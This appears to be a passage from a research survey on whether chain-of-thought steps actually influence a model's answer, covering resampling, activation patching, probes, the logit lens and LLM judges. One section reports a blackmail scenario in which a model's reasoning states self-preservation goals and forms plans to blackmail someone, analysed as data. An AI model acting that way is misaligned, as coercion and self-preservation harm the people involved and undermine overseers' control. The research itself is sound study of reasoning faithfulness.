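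The score also inherits the weakness of truncation. If the model is still far from a solution, the probability of y\* may be near zero with either version of the step, so the score will be low even if later steps depend heavily on that step. Zhao and colleagues report that later steps tend to have higher scores. These steps may matter more, but some of the trend could come from asking for the answer too early.

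They also removed many steps at once, which can expose redundancy that single deletions hide. On competition mathematics problems, removing the lowest-scoring half of the steps from a 120-billion-parameter model's traces preserved most of its accuracy, while removing high-scoring steps quickly reduced it. If the low-scoring steps had mostly been backups for one another, removing them together should have reduced accuracy more. The result doesn't show that each removed step did no work, since the remaining half may have contained enough for the model to reconstruct what was missing.

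### Regeneration

After a researcher removes a sentence, a model that continues freely may replace it with a quite different one, so the rollout passes the filter for counterfactual importance. But the model may then return to the original idea three sentences later. The answer then stays the same, so the idea appears not to matter.

Macar and colleagues measure this tendency as resilience. They resample from the sentence, look for the closest match in the new continuation, resample again from there if the match is close enough, and count the rounds until the idea stays away. They then restrict the comparison to rollouts in which the content never returns:

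counterfactual++ importance(Sᵢ) = KL[ p(A′ | Tⱼ ≉ Sᵢ for all j ≥ i) ‖ p(A) ]

In the blackmail scenario, all types of sentence scored about the same on ordinary counterfactual importance. Under the extended measure, sentences that form a plan scored noticeably higher, while statements about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", scored only about 0.001 to 0.003. These statements were also the easiest to remove, disappearing after one to four rounds.

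The high scores for plans need some caution, because whether a plan to blackmail someone returns later in the trace depends partly on what the model has decided by then. Rollouts in which no such plan ever appears will mostly be ones in which the model chose something else, so a large difference in outcomes is expected even if the original sentence was one of several ways of reaching the same decision. This problem affects the low scores for self-preservation less, because removing those statements entirely still made almost no difference. Macar and colleagues call that result suggestive, and note that the statements' lack of influence doesn't establish what the model represents internally.

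### Text editing against activation patching

In any test that changes the words, the new text itself can affect what the model does next. Activation patching keeps the text the same and swaps in activations from another run, so it shows whether the model's later computation uses what the model represents at that step.

An example with invented names shows how Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane's two tests work on a lookup problem. Suppose the prompt includes the facts that Dorv's teacher is Melk, Melk's rival is Tasp, and Quen's rival is Brol. The model has to name the rival of Dorv's teacher. It writes "Melk" as step 1 and "Tasp" as step 2, then answers Tasp.

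For the text edit, the researchers would change "Melk" to "Quen" in step 1, discard everything after it and let the model continue. For the patch, they would first run a version of the problem in which Dorv's teacher is Quen, and store the activations at the point where the model writes that name. They would then rerun the original problem and, at one layer, substitute those activations at the point where the model has written "Melk". In both tests, the step counts as load-bearing only if the answer becomes Brol. This criterion is strict because disruption alone could produce a wrong answer, but is unlikely to produce Brol.

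The real problems took between two and six lookups, with 50 problems of each length. Only runs with a correct answer in the right format counted, which left 224 of 250 for Qwen3-4B and 120 of 250 for the smaller Qwen3-1.7B. For Qwen3-4B, the switch rate was 88.2% under text editing (873 cases) and 76.9% under patching at layer 8 (851 cases). In the item-by-item comparison, 111 cases switched only under the edit and 14 only under the patch, a gap of 11.4 percentage points.

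Several controls support the patching result:

- Patching the same activations into a random part of the trace produced the predicted answer in only 11.3% of cases.
- Patching after the model had given its answer never changed it.
- When the researchers patched in a name from an unrelated problem, the model gave that name as its answer in 1% to 15% of cases, so it was not simply repeating whatever they inserted.
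- Patching the underlying fact in the prompt, and letting the model write its whole trace again, switched 83% of answers. The researchers treat this as the most that patching could achieve.

They conclude that text editing overstates how far the model relies on its stated steps. The last control makes this less certain. The names and facts are invented, so the model can only get them from the prompt, and fully replacing the relevant fact should change the answer nearly every time. Patching that fact failed in 17% of cases, which suggests that patching often transfers the content incompletely. Text editing, at 88.2%, also exceeds the supposed maximum of 83%. Some of the 11.4-point difference may therefore come from patching missing real effects rather than text editing producing false ones. The paper also puts stated steps at about 96% of the maximum, but its figures for layer 8 give 93% (76.9/83).

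The result also depends on which layer is patched. Patching worked in 78.3% of cases at layer 4 but had no effect by layer 20 of 36. The researchers suggest that the model has already processed the step by then. Someone who tested only layer 20 would have concluded that none of the stated steps did any work.

The gap between the tests was widest on the easiest problems, falling from 20.2 points with two lookups to 6.6 points with six. Patching rates for Qwen3-4B stayed between 75% and 79%, so the gap must have narrowed mostly because text edits lost some of their effect on longer problems. In the smaller model, patching switched 54.8% of answers overall and text editing switched 67.6%. Its patching rate fell from 68.4% with two lookups to 29.7% with six. On this evidence, the smaller model relied less on its written steps as the problems grew longer and the larger one did not, though two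 models from one family can't establish a general effect of size.

Lookup problems also lack most of the features that make ordinary traces hard to test. Each intermediate name appears once as a step, the next step needs it, and the trace contains no alternative routes to the answer or self-checks. The 76.9% is therefore a poor guide to mathematics solutions, where redundancy could considerably lower the share of steps that the answer depends on.

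### "Causal" is not a single criterion

Causal tests disagree partly because they differ in what happens after the intervention. When Bogdan and colleagues forced the model to answer at each sentence, calculations had the largest effects. When they let the model continue on the same traces, sentences that made plans or expressed uncertainty had larger effects than calculations. Both results are plausible, because a calculation changes what the model can answer immediately, while a plan changes which calculations it does later.

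Tests also differ in what they hold fixed. Du and colleagues gave a model 100 posts about personal disputes, with and without a hint about who was in the wrong. Without the hint, 58% of responses contained a consequential step, but with it only 15% did. The hint stayed in the prompt during the test and had largely settled the answer, so the reasoning had little left to change. Macar and colleagues took traces written under a hint and moved the opening sentences into a prompt without it. The more sentences they moved, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. The rise was usually gradual, with no single decisive sentence. The two studies used different models and questions, but the contrast suggests that the same hinted reasoning could appear to do no work in one experiment and influence the answer in the other. The gradual rise also shows how a series of steps can shift an answer even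 if none of them passes a threshold of 0.1.

The choice of threshold greatly affects how many steps are judged to do no work. Du and colleagues found that 98.2% of steps in one set of solutions by Qwen3-1.7B fell below their threshold for being consequential. Zhao and colleagues used a threshold of 0.005, one-twentieth as high, and classed nearly 60% of steps as decorative for Qwen3.6-35B and over 30% for Kimi-K2.6. These percentages are not directly comparable because the models and measures differ, but a threshold twenty times higher will leave many more steps below it. The lower threshold is practical only because Zhao and colleagues read probabilities directly from the model. With rollouts, getting a standard error of 0.005 on the difference between two probabilities near 0.5 would take about 20,000 rollouts for each probability.

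So when we report that a causal test found a step performative, we also need to state what replaced the step, whether the model could continue, what stayed fixed and how small an effect counted as none. In the 17 × 24 trace, deleting step 3 while keeping step 4 would probably change nothing, and resampling would give step 3 an advantage near zero. But if we changed step 3 to 17 × 4 = 78, removed the later steps and let the model continue, the answer would probably become 418.

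## How do activation probes tell that a model has settled on its answer?

Unlike causal tests, activation probes don't change the trace. They predict the model's answer from its activations while it is still writing. If a probe predicts 408 at step 2 of the 17 × 24 trace and at every later step, a researcher would conclude that the model had settled on 408 by step 2.

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers, often several thousand long, called a hidden state. The last layer's hidden state determines which token the model writes next. A trained probe is a small classifier that takes hidden states as input. Researchers collect hidden states from many traces, label them with what they want to predict (here, the final answer), fit the classifier, and test it on new questions. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought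 Reasoning* (2026) points out that a successful probe shows that the information is present, not that the model uses it.

### Training a probe on the model's final answer

Boppana and colleagues studied multiple-choice questions with four options, so their probe only has to choose between A, B, C and D. The label is the answer the model eventually gave, right or wrong. They built the probe as follows:

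1. They ran the model on MMLU-Redux, a corrected set of exam questions in 57 subjects, and stored the hidden states for every token and layer.
2. During training, they cut each trace at a random point and kept only the hidden states up to the cut.
3. The probe gives each remaining token a learned weight, combines the hidden states according to these weights, and turns the result into a probability for each option. This weighting is why they call it an attention probe.
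4. They trained a separate probe for each layer, then applied it at every point in traces from 528 new questions.

The random cuts matter because a probe trained only on complete traces could learn to rely on the last few sentences, where the model usually writes its answer.

For the largest model, DeepSeek-R1, the best attention probe predicted the final answer with 87.98% accuracy, averaged over all positions in each trace. A linear probe, which used the hidden state of a single token, reached 31.85%, close to chance. The researchers conclude that the model doesn't keep its answer available at every token, so a probe has to use earlier tokens to find it. This is plausible, but they trained the linear probe with settings chosen for the attention probe. Lowering the learning rate by a factor of 100 reduced the attention probe's own accuracy to about 25.5%, so the linear probe might have done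 better with settings tuned for it.

They also trained an attention probe on random labels, which scored 28.24%. They take this as evidence that the real probe reads out an existing answer instead of working one out. But random labels contain no pattern that could carry over to new questions, so any probe trained on them should score near chance. The result therefore can't rule out that the real probe partly works out the answer itself by combining clues from different tokens.

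A model can still change its answer after the probe's probability passes a threshold, which is the simplest rule for deciding that it has settled. In one trace, the model was asked what a line of Python 3 code prints, and the probe reached 90% confidence in an answer that was right for Python 2. At step 38 the reasoning mentioned the difference between the versions, and both the text and the probe's reading changed. For a stricter category, the researchers required at least 90% confidence at the start of the reasoning and at every later step, and 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 traces met this standard. A rule of this kind needs the whole trace, so it can identify the moment of commitment only after the reasoning has ended.

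### The logit lens

Li and colleagues use a readout that needs no training. A model turns its last hidden state into probabilities for the next token, and the logit lens applies the same conversion to a hidden state from an earlier layer. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) describes the calculation, which amounts to

p = softmax( W · LN(h) + b )

where h is the hidden state, LN rescales it, W and b are the model's own output weights, and softmax turns the resulting scores (logits) into probabilities that add up to 1.

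The logit lens can sometimes show an answer before the model has written any reasoning. *MicroLens* (2026) gives an example in which the answer is Canberra and the question mentions a landmark outside the city. The lens ranks "Canberra" first at the question mark by layer 27 of 34, long before the model writes "Australia" in its reasoning.

Li and colleagues apply the lens at the end of each step and record the probability of the correct answer's token. If it is above 0.3, they count the model as committed. They then check whether the correct answer has appeared in the text so far, which gives each step two yes-or-no labels. From these they calculate two measures:

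- Belief-CoT Agreement (BCA) is the share of steps at which the two labels match.
- The Convergence Timing Gap (CTG) is the number of steps by which commitment comes before the written answer. It is negative if the text comes first.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the lens gives 408 a probability of 0.02, 0.04, 0.45, 0.97, 0.97 and 0.98 over the six steps of the multiplication trace. The model then counts as committed from step 3, and the text contains 408 from step 4. The two labels differ only at step 3, so BCA is 5/6, or 83%, and CTG is 1.

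The researchers sort the mismatches into five overlapping types:

| Type | What triggers it | Share of detections |
|---|---|---|
| Confabulated step | The labels disagree, and the answer's probability changes by less than 0.02 between adjacent steps | 58.0% |
| Hidden reasoning | The probability changes sharply, but the text label stays the same | 19.9% |
| Contradictory state | The lens and the text label disagree with high confidence | 15.5% |
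| Silent error correction | The labels disagree for several steps, then match again without a correction in the text | 5.2% |
| Premature convergence | CTG is 2 or more | 1.4% |

These are shares of 168,302 detections across nine models and seven sets of problems. One step can trigger several detectors, so 58.0% is not the share of steps that are confabulated. The low share for premature convergence is also misleading, because that label applies to a whole trace, whereas a single long trace can contain dozens of confabulated steps. In one model, 44.1% of traces showed premature convergence.

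The definition of a confabulated step leaves out much of what a reader might call performative. If the lens had given 408 a probability of 0.97 from step 1 onwards, steps 2 and 3, which calculate 340 and 68, would count as confabulated. The check in step 5 and the restatement in step 6 would not, because by then the text contains 408 and the two labels match.

### How low is 61.9%?

Li and colleagues describe the average BCA of 61.9% as low, but the score depends heavily on where in the trace the answer appears. If a five-step trace states its answer only in the last step, a lens that never detected commitment would score 80%. Without such a baseline for each set of problems, we can't tell whether 61.9% reflects a large timing gap.

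Scores also vary widely around the average. Qwen2.5-32B scored 4.4% on ProsQA, a set of graph-planning problems, and 89.7% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the exam questions above. On MMLU-Pro, the 7B and 32B versions of Qwen2.5 both scored about 90%, but the 14B version scored 19.3%. A difference in how the models format their answers, or in how well the text check recognizes them, seems at least as likely to explain this as a difference in when the models reason, since it would be strange for that timing to change so much at 14B and then change back.

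Moving the threshold from 0.3 to anywhere between 0.1 and 0.5 changed average BCA by less than 0.003, presumably because most readings are close to 0 or 1. The exact choice of threshold therefore matters little, but this doesn't show that the readings are correct, because wrong readings close to 0 or 1 would be just as insensitive to it.

### Tuned lens and Patchscopes

The logit lens assumes that middle layers store information in the same form as the last layer. The tuned lens relaxes this assumption by training a small correction for each layer. When Li and colleagues trained a tuned lens on 30 problems per set-up, its yes-or-no labels matched those of the logit lens on at least 99.2% of steps in all four set-ups. But both lenses read the same hidden state through the same output weights, so comparing them is closer to a test of reliability than of validity, in Campbell and Fiske's terms.

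Patchscopes is a more independent check. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) groups it with activation patching, although Patchscopes is meant to have the model itself decode the transferred hidden state. Over 8,864 steps, Patchscopes agreed with the logit lens on 75.6% of steps at middle layers and 74.7% at the final layer. In nearly all the disagreements, Patchscopes recovered the correct answer and the logit lens did not. The opposite happened on 0.0% of steps at middle layers and 1.5% at the final layer.

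Li and colleagues conclude that the lens is conservative, meaning that when it detects commitment, a second method confirms it. The one-sided pattern is weaker support for this than it seems, because a lens that never detected anything would also produce no cases where it found the answer and the other method did not. They report elsewhere that the answer's probability is near chance in early layers and often rises sharply only near the end, so detections at middle layers may have been rare. To judge the conclusion, we would need to know how often both methods found the answer.

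A conservative lens also does not make 61.9% the lower bound on agreement that they suggest. Missing a commitment after the text has stated the answer creates a false mismatch and lowers BCA, but missing one before then hides a real mismatch and raises BCA.

### Forced answering as a cross-check

Forced answering measures a model's commitment to an answer without reading its hidden states. Boppana and colleagues insert the marker that ends the model's thinking, followed by the opening of an answer field, then compare the probabilities the model assigns to the four answer letters.

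For DeepSeek-R1 on the exam questions, forced answers and the probe were both accurate from the start of the reasoning. When they disagreed early on, the forced answer more often matched the model's eventual answer. Forced answers were less reliable in smaller models. For the 14B and 32B versions, their accuracy fell in the second half of the trace, while the probe's did not. The researchers suggest that a model interrupted mid-reasoning may answer from whatever it is working on. A model interrupted while ruling out option C could then answer C.

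Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, made the model answer after every sentence of its reasoning and compared each answer with the one it gave after its full trace. They call a step a "mid-guess" if the model is confident in an answer other than its final one, and a "final-guess" if it is confident in its final answer. The commitment boundary is the step with the largest rise in confidence. In one model's solutions to competition math problems, this rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest, so the model seemed to commit abruptly rather than gradually. The boundary came after 13% to 23% of the reasoning in one model and 43% to 68% in another, depending on the problems.

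These figures leave out traces in which the model could answer correctly without any reasoning. That makes sense for studying how reasoning changes an answer, but it removes the traces most likely to be performative throughout. Scalena and colleagues acknowledge that the forcing text can itself push a model into an early answer.

They then trained attention probes to predict the labels from forced answering. On problems like those used in training, the probes detected the boundary on time or up to two steps late in 62% to 98% of traces, depending on the model, but identified the exact step in only 4% to 27%. This is accurate enough for stopping a model early to save text, but less suitable for labeling individual steps, since every error puts some steps on the wrong side of the boundary.

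Forced answering can also produce very different labels depending on the rule for locating commitment. *Drop the Act* (2026) places commitment at the first step where the forced answer is correct and labels every later step performative. If the model guessed correctly by luck after step 1 of a four-option question, the rest of the trace would be labeled performative, even if the model changed its mind twice before returning to that option.

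### Whose answer does the probe follow?

The attention probe of Boppana and colleagues predicts the model's own answer, while the lens readings of Li and colleagues track the correct one. These are the same when the model is right. But suppose the correct answer is 408, and the model settles on 398 before writing anything, then writes a page of reasoning that never mentions 408. Neither the lens nor the text shows a commitment to 408, so the labels match at every step and BCA is 100%, even though the page only justifies an answer already chosen.

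Such cases may not be typical, since BCA was higher on correctly answered problems in the two models for which Li and colleagues report the comparison. The opposite also occurs. On one science question, the lens assigned the correct option, B, a probability of at least 0.89 throughout 15 steps, while the written calculation gave a speed of 0.5 m/s instead of 1.58 m/s. The researchers say that in a sense the model "knows" the answer. Even if it does, the lens reading doesn't show that the model had settled on giving that answer.

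Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, tested whether a probe trained on the model's own answers predicts those answers rather than the correct ones. On 102 questions that the model Qwen3-8B got wrong, their attention probe chose the model's answer 79.8% of the time and the correct one 11.5% of the time. This supports training probes on the model's own answers to find out when it settled on one.

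### Settled, or about to be written?

A hidden state also has to contain the information the model needs to write its next few words, so a probe might find an answer there because the model is about to mention it.

An example from Li and colleagues suggests that this affects the logit lens. Qwen2.5-14B had to find the minimum of a product of two sums. At step 2 it applied a standard inequality to show that the product is at least 16, but the lens gave 16 a probability of 0.00. At step 3 the model wrote "Therefore, the minimum value is 16", and the probability rose to 1.00. The researchers class this as hidden reasoning, although the model had written out the whole inference at step 2. They accept that in derivations like this the lens may detect the model's commitment to an answer token but miss its knowledge of the solution. If so, the lens can date the model's commitment too late as well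 as too early.

Han and colleagues used puzzles with several candidate answers to test whether probes can predict a model's final answer or only the candidate it is about to name. They took hidden states from the token just before the model first named a wrong candidate in its trace, before it had named the right one. They trained one probe on these states to predict the candidate about to be named and another to predict the final answer. For Qwen3.5-4B, the first probe was right 96.6% of the time (23.4% by chance) and the second 22.1% (18.6% by chance). Accuracy in predicting the final answer rose only shortly before the model wrote it in its conclusion, from 18.2% sixteen tokens before to 85.7% one token before.

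Someone using these probes could easily have mistaken a passing mention for a decision. But the order reversed when the researchers switched to Qwen3-8B, exam questions, and an attention probe like that of Boppana and colleagues. The probe for the final answer beat its baseline by 62.8 percentage points, while the probe for the next option mentioned beat its own by 23.0. The final-answer probe could read the answer even before the trace had referred to any option by letter. Copying the most recently mentioned letter would have gained only 17.5 points, so the probe did more than repeat recent text.

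The model, task, probe and positions all changed together, so we can't tell which change reversed the result. The evidence suggests that attention probes on multiple-choice questions detect a real signal about the final answer. The evidence is weaker for single-token readouts in long derivations, where the model writes many intermediate values.

### Does "post-commitment" describe the confabulated steps?

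Li and colleagues describe confabulated steps as continuation after the model has settled, but their rule does not require the answer's probability to be high. A step also counts as confabulated if the text already contains the correct answer while the lens's probability for that answer stays flat near zero, even though the lens then shows no sign of commitment.

All 5,880 of Gemma 3 27B's mismatches were classed as confabulated steps. The researchers attribute this to logit soft-capping, which limits the range of a model's output scores and so keeps the probabilities from moving enough to trigger the other detectors. This explanation may be incomplete, since the 12B model from the same family produced all the usual types. Leaving out the 27B model changes the overall share only from 58.0% to 56.5%, but its results show that a flat reading is enough for a step to be classed as confabulated.

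A more serious problem is that an estimated 85.4% of confabulated steps came from traces without premature convergence, where the lens did not detect commitment two or more steps before the text stated the answer. Li and colleagues present this as evidence that confabulation is more than a by-product of early commitment. It also makes "post-commitment" harder to defend. If the lens detects commitment at most one step before the text states the answer, and its reading then stays above the threshold, a trace can contain at most one mismatch in which the model has settled on an answer that the text has not yet stated. Most of the 85.4% must therefore have arisen in some other way.

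There are at least two possible explanations. The text may mention the correct answer first, while the lens's reading for that answer stays low afterwards. This would fit MMLU-Pro, where the answer tended to appear in the text before the lens picked it up, and 99.4% of confabulated steps were in traces without premature convergence. If the text check searches for an option's letter, it could find a match as soon as the model starts going through the options. Alternatively, the lens may show the correct answer throughout a trace that never states it, as in the speed calculation. "Post-commitment" fairly describes the second case if we trust the lens, but not the first.

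The researchers examined the probabilities for 1,704 confabulated steps in 314 traces. The correct answer's probability averaged 0.851 and stayed above 0.3 throughout, so the description fits these steps. But they make up less than 2% of all confabulated steps, and they seem unlikely to be representative if steps with a flat, low probability are also labeled confabulated. The committed answer never changed during these steps, but this adds little because the definition already excludes any step where the probability moves by 0.02 or more. Reporting the answer's probability for every confabulated step, and whether the lens or the text came first, would show how many of the 58.0% follow a commitment.

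## Can judges pick out the steps that causal tests find important?

If the text of a step reveals its effect on the answer, a good LLM judge should be able to predict the result of a causal test. Du and colleagues tested this for importance rather than performativity. They had judges estimate how far each step had changed the model's chance of reaching its answer, then compared these estimates with advantages measured from rollouts.

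### The traces, the judges and the critics

Du and colleagues took 30 math problems from each of six collections, ranging from simple word problems (GSM8K) to competition papers (AIME 24, 25 and 26). Three small models, Qwen3-1.7B, 4B and 8B, each wrote ten solutions to every problem with thinking mode off, which makes their solutions much shorter. This gave 1,800 solutions per model, typically with dozens of steps and sometimes over a hundred. They also collected solutions from the 1.7B model with thinking mode on, which can run to hundreds of steps. They ran 50 rollouts at each step and counted a step as consequential if its advantage was above 0.1 or below -0.1.

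The judges were Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and the newer Qwen3.6-27B. For each step, the judge received the question, the correct answer, the full solution and the step itself, and had to estimate the step's advantage as a number between −1 and 1. The prompt precisely defined advantage, which is what the causal test measures. It also warned that most steps are routine and told the judge to consider how likely the final answer was before and after the step.

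The researchers also fine-tuned the same four models as "critics". A critic predicts the probability that a continuation will end in the solution's own answer, without writing any text. The change in this prediction from before a step to after it gives the step's advantage. They trained the critics on 80% of the solutions from five of the collections, then tested judges and critics on the remaining 20% (in distribution) and on the sixth collection, AMC 23, which the critics had never seen (out of distribution). Unless stated otherwise, the results below are for solutions by Qwen3-1.7B with thinking mode off.

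### Scoring a search for rare steps

Only 1.8% of in-distribution steps and 2.3% of out-of-distribution steps were consequential. Accuracy is misleading when consequential steps are this rare. Of 1,000 in-distribution steps, about 18 would be consequential, so a judge that never flags anything would be 98.2% accurate. A judge that finds 9 of the 18 and wrongly flags 27 others is much more useful, but it would be only 96.4% accurate.

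Du and colleagues use the area under the precision-recall curve (PR-AUC) instead. Precision is the share of flagged steps that are consequential, and recall is the share of consequential steps that the judge flags. The useful judge above has a precision of 9/36, or 25%, and a recall of 9/18, or 50%. To draw the curve, we rank all steps by the size of the judge's estimate and move down the list, calculating precision and recall as we flag more steps. The area under the curve is the average precision over all levels of recall. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about the share of consequential steps, which is 0.018 here.

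Even a judge that knew every step's true advantage would score below 1, because the reference labels come from a limited number of rollouts and some are wrong. The researchers therefore estimate a noise ceiling, the best score we could expect given the noise in the labels. They split each step's rollouts into two halves, rank the steps using one half, and score the ranking against labels from the other. This gives a ceiling of about 0.6, which is conservative because 25 rollouts give noisier labels than 50. An optimistic version scores the same ranking against labels from all 50 rollouts, which include the 25 used for the ranking.

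The ceiling is how well a second round of measurement predicts the first. The limit on what a perfect reader could learn from the text may be much lower.

### The scores

The best untrained judge, Qwen3.6-27B, scored 0.065 in distribution and 0.080 out of distribution. The respective ceilings are 9 and 6 times higher. A score of 0.065 means that, averaged over levels of recall, about one in 15 flagged steps was consequential, compared with one in 55 for random flagging. So the judge got some useful information from the text, but far too little for anyone to rely on its verdict about a single step.

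The 1.7B judge scored 0.021 in distribution, barely above chance, and larger, stronger judges scored progressively higher. The prompt also mattered. When the researchers asked for the probability of the answer at successive points and calculated the advantage themselves, judges of every size scored close to chance (0.018 to 0.027). Asking the best judge for the advantage directly roughly tripled its score. Since changing the prompt had such a large effect, this judge might score above 0.065 with a different prompt.

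Fine-tuning helped considerably, but mainly on solutions that ended in a wrong answer. The critics scored 0.28 to 0.30 in distribution and 0.18 to 0.32 out of distribution on these solutions, or about half the ceiling. They scored only 0.065 to 0.10 on solutions that ended in the correct answer. The frequency of consequential steps doesn't explain this gap, because they were not much rarer in correct solutions. The critics were 10 to 15 times better than chance on incorrect solutions and 3.5 to 5 times better than chance on correct ones.

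The difference was even clearer for the steps the critics ranked highest. In incorrect in-distribution solutions, 55% to 60% of the top 0.5% of steps were consequential, close to the ceiling of about 61%. In correct solutions, 8% to 16% were, against a ceiling of 72%. A critic's few highest-ranked steps would therefore often include the step where a solution went wrong, but they would usually miss the insight behind a correct solution.

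The pattern was similar for solutions by Qwen3-8B. With thinking mode on, only about 0.5% of steps were consequential and the ceiling fell to about 0.3. Critics trained on these traces scored 0.037 to 0.066 in distribution, which is 8 to 14 times chance but further below the ceiling than before.

Larger critics did little better than small ones, which Du and colleagues take as evidence that the text of a correct solution may contain little usable information about which steps mattered. This could also happen if the critics had too few examples to learn from. The whole set of Qwen3-1.7B solutions contained only about 2,400 consequential steps, including those in the test sets. Critics trained on ten times as many might do better, so these results don't establish how much information the text contains.

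The scoring is also strict. A judge gets no credit for flagging the step just before the consequential one, and correctly flagging a step that caused a jump counts as a false alarm if the changepoint method discards that jump. These problems probably lower the scores somewhat, but they affect correct and incorrect solutions alike, so they seem unlikely to explain the difference in scores between them.

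### Why were incorrect solutions easier?

Du and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that incorrect solutions often contain an easy cue, because the steps most often labeled consequential in them were those that state the final answer. The researchers suggest that the model often invents a wrong answer at the end instead of building towards it. A critic could then score well by looking for sentences like "So the answer is 398", without understanding the reasoning. The second explanation is that an obvious mistake is easier to spot than the step that made a correct answer possible.

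Another experiment in the same paper helps to separate these. In the main experiment, the researchers measured each step's advantage towards the answer the solution gave, whether right or wrong. They then repeated the analysis with advantage towards the *correct* answer. Suppose that just before the end of an incorrect solution, 20% of continuations give 398 and 5% give the correct answer, 408. The model then writes "So the answer is 398", and every continuation gives 398. The step's advantage is 0.80 for 398 but only −0.05 for 408, so it is consequential in the first analysis but not in the second. A mistake that lowers the chance of 408 from 70% to 10% is consequential in both.

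If the critics were good at spotting mistakes, they should have kept their lead on incorrect solutions in the second analysis, but relative to chance they did at least as well on correct ones. This favors the easy cue as an explanation but doesn't prove it. Consequential steps in incorrect solutions were rarer under this definition (0.3% to 1.2% of steps), which gave the critics fewer examples to learn from. On the hardest problems, the model may also never have had much chance of reaching the correct answer, so even a serious mistake would barely lower that chance.

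The precision figures fit the same explanation. In incorrect solutions, the critics' precision was near the ceiling for the top 0.5% of steps but fell to about half the ceiling for the top 2%. We would expect this if a few steps were very easy to recognize and the rest were hard. Rescoring the critics without the steps that state an answer would test this more directly.

*Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) studies a related task, finding the step labeled as the decisive error in records of AI agents' failures. In the largest set of records, always picking the last step is right 52.1% of the time. A classifier that considers each step's written reasoning separately finds the labeled step in 95.2% of records, and in 90.8% of those where the error is not in the last step. The wording of individual steps was therefore enough to find most of the labeled errors without comparing how the steps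 fit together. The labels come from annotation rather than rollouts, so these numbers don't carry over to math solutions. But they are a good reason to compare any judge or critic with simple rules based on position and wording before concluding that it understands a trace.

### Categories predict averages, not single steps

These results may seem hard to reconcile with those of Bogdan and colleagues, who used GPT-4o to sort sentences into eight categories. They found that sentences that made a plan or managed uncertainty (for instance, by expressing doubt or going back to try something else) had larger average effects than calculations or recalled facts. The pattern was similar in a second model, with 8 billion parameters, on the same problems.

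One reason is that calculations are more predictable. When the researchers had the model replace a sentence with a new one, the meaning changed more often for plans and expressions of doubt than for calculations. Once a plan is in place, the calculation that follows is largely fixed.

Du and colleagues found partly the same ranking. With thinking mode off, uncertainty management and self-checks were the steps most often consequential in correct solutions. With thinking mode on, uncertainty management and calculations ranked highest. But Bogdan and colleagues found that self-checks had fairly low importance. The studies use different models and measures and divide traces differently, so this disagreement has several possible explanations. One is position, since the self-checks in the 20 traces tended to come in the second half, when the answer may already have been nearly settled. Another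 is that models with thinking mode off rarely check their work, and may do so mainly when something has gone wrong.

Attention scores point to similar categories of sentence, but they are weaker evidence. Bogdan and colleagues found that the parts of the network that concentrate on a few earlier sentences attended most to plans, expressions of doubt and self-checks. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) used the same approach on another model and also found that many of the sentences that received the most attention were planning or self-reflection. Neither result shows that these sentences affected the answer. In the first study, the attention a sentence received correlated at only 0.22 with its measured effect on later sentences, and the researchers acknowledge that a sentence's position confounds its attention score.

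A category of steps can matter more on average and still be a poor guide to whether a particular step matters. Suppose, as an invented example, that 200 of 1,000 steps express uncertainty, and that 5% of these are consequential, compared with 1% of the other 800. Then 18 steps are consequential, 10 among the 200 and 8 among the rest, which matches the 1.8% rate in the experiment. Steps that express uncertainty are five times as likely to matter, and a large enough study would detect this. But a judge that flags all 200 is wrong about 95% of them and misses 8 of the 18 consequential steps. Its PR-AUC would be about 0.04, which is twice the chance level but far below a ceiling of 0.6. The best untrained judge scored only slightly higher, at 0.065, so it could be relying largely on which kinds of step tend to matter.

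The two self-checks from the geometry solution are a real example of the same problem. In the first, the model raises a possible error in the problem setup, and in the second, 85 steps later, a possible error in the coordinates of point A. A judge that scores steps by category must give both the same score, but the first had no effect and the second had an advantage of 0.42. A judge that read the rest of the solution could find that only the second check uncovered a sign error. Even then, it would need an estimate of how likely the model was to reach its answer without that check, which was 52% in the rollouts. If the model had been about to catch the error anyway, the same words would have had an advantage close to zero.

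Finer categories might help judges a little. *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes checks made partway through a solution from checks of a finished answer. The first kind was more common, at 19.1 per trace compared with 6.1. When a check partway through led to an explicit correction, the corrected statement was more likely to be right than the original, and the model was more likely to use it in deriving a correct answer. Many checks of a finished answer simply restate it. A single "self-checking" category combines the two kinds. However, Lee and colleagues relied on the text to determine which statements the model "used", so a causal test might not find the same difference.

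### Would a better reader do better?

The untrained judges had at most 32 billion parameters, and scores were still rising with judge strength. As of early October 2026, no one seems to have published a repeat of the experiment with a frontier model as the judge. The stronger judges that Mittal and Arike tested, including GPT-4.1, had to find illogical steps planted by the researchers. A reader can in principle recognize such a step from the text alone, but a step's advantage also depends on continuations that are not in the text.

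Lee and colleagues come closer to testing a strong reader. They had Gemini 3 Pro mark which earlier steps each step builds on, for instance as a premise or as the plan it carries out. These links did not match well with the effects of blocking attention from one step to another. Human annotators who marked the links independently agreed closely (a Krippendorff's α of 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement), so careful reading is at least consistent here, but Gemini's links were less accurate. Blocking attention is also an imperfect standard, because its results correlate only weakly with those of resampling. Both methods concern the effect of one step on another, which may differ from the first step's effect on the answer.

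People struggle with a similar task. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) showed 80 university graduates the reasoning of two models on simple word problems. For each of 50 sentences, the participants had to say which of four earlier sentences would change it if deleted. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Even when at least half of them chose the same option, that option was right only about 40% of the time.

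The test's design may partly explain this striking result. In one question, the later sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters". An earlier sentence had already given the length of a sprint, but the correct choice was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Levy and colleagues had the model always choose its most likely next word, so that random sampling could not affect the result. But if two continuations are almost equally likely, deleting a phrase can switch the model from one to the other, even if the phrase carried no information that the later sentence needed. A reader who chose the sentence about the sprint's length would have been wrong about the experiment's result, but may still have understood the logic of the solution.

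### Low advantage does not mean performative

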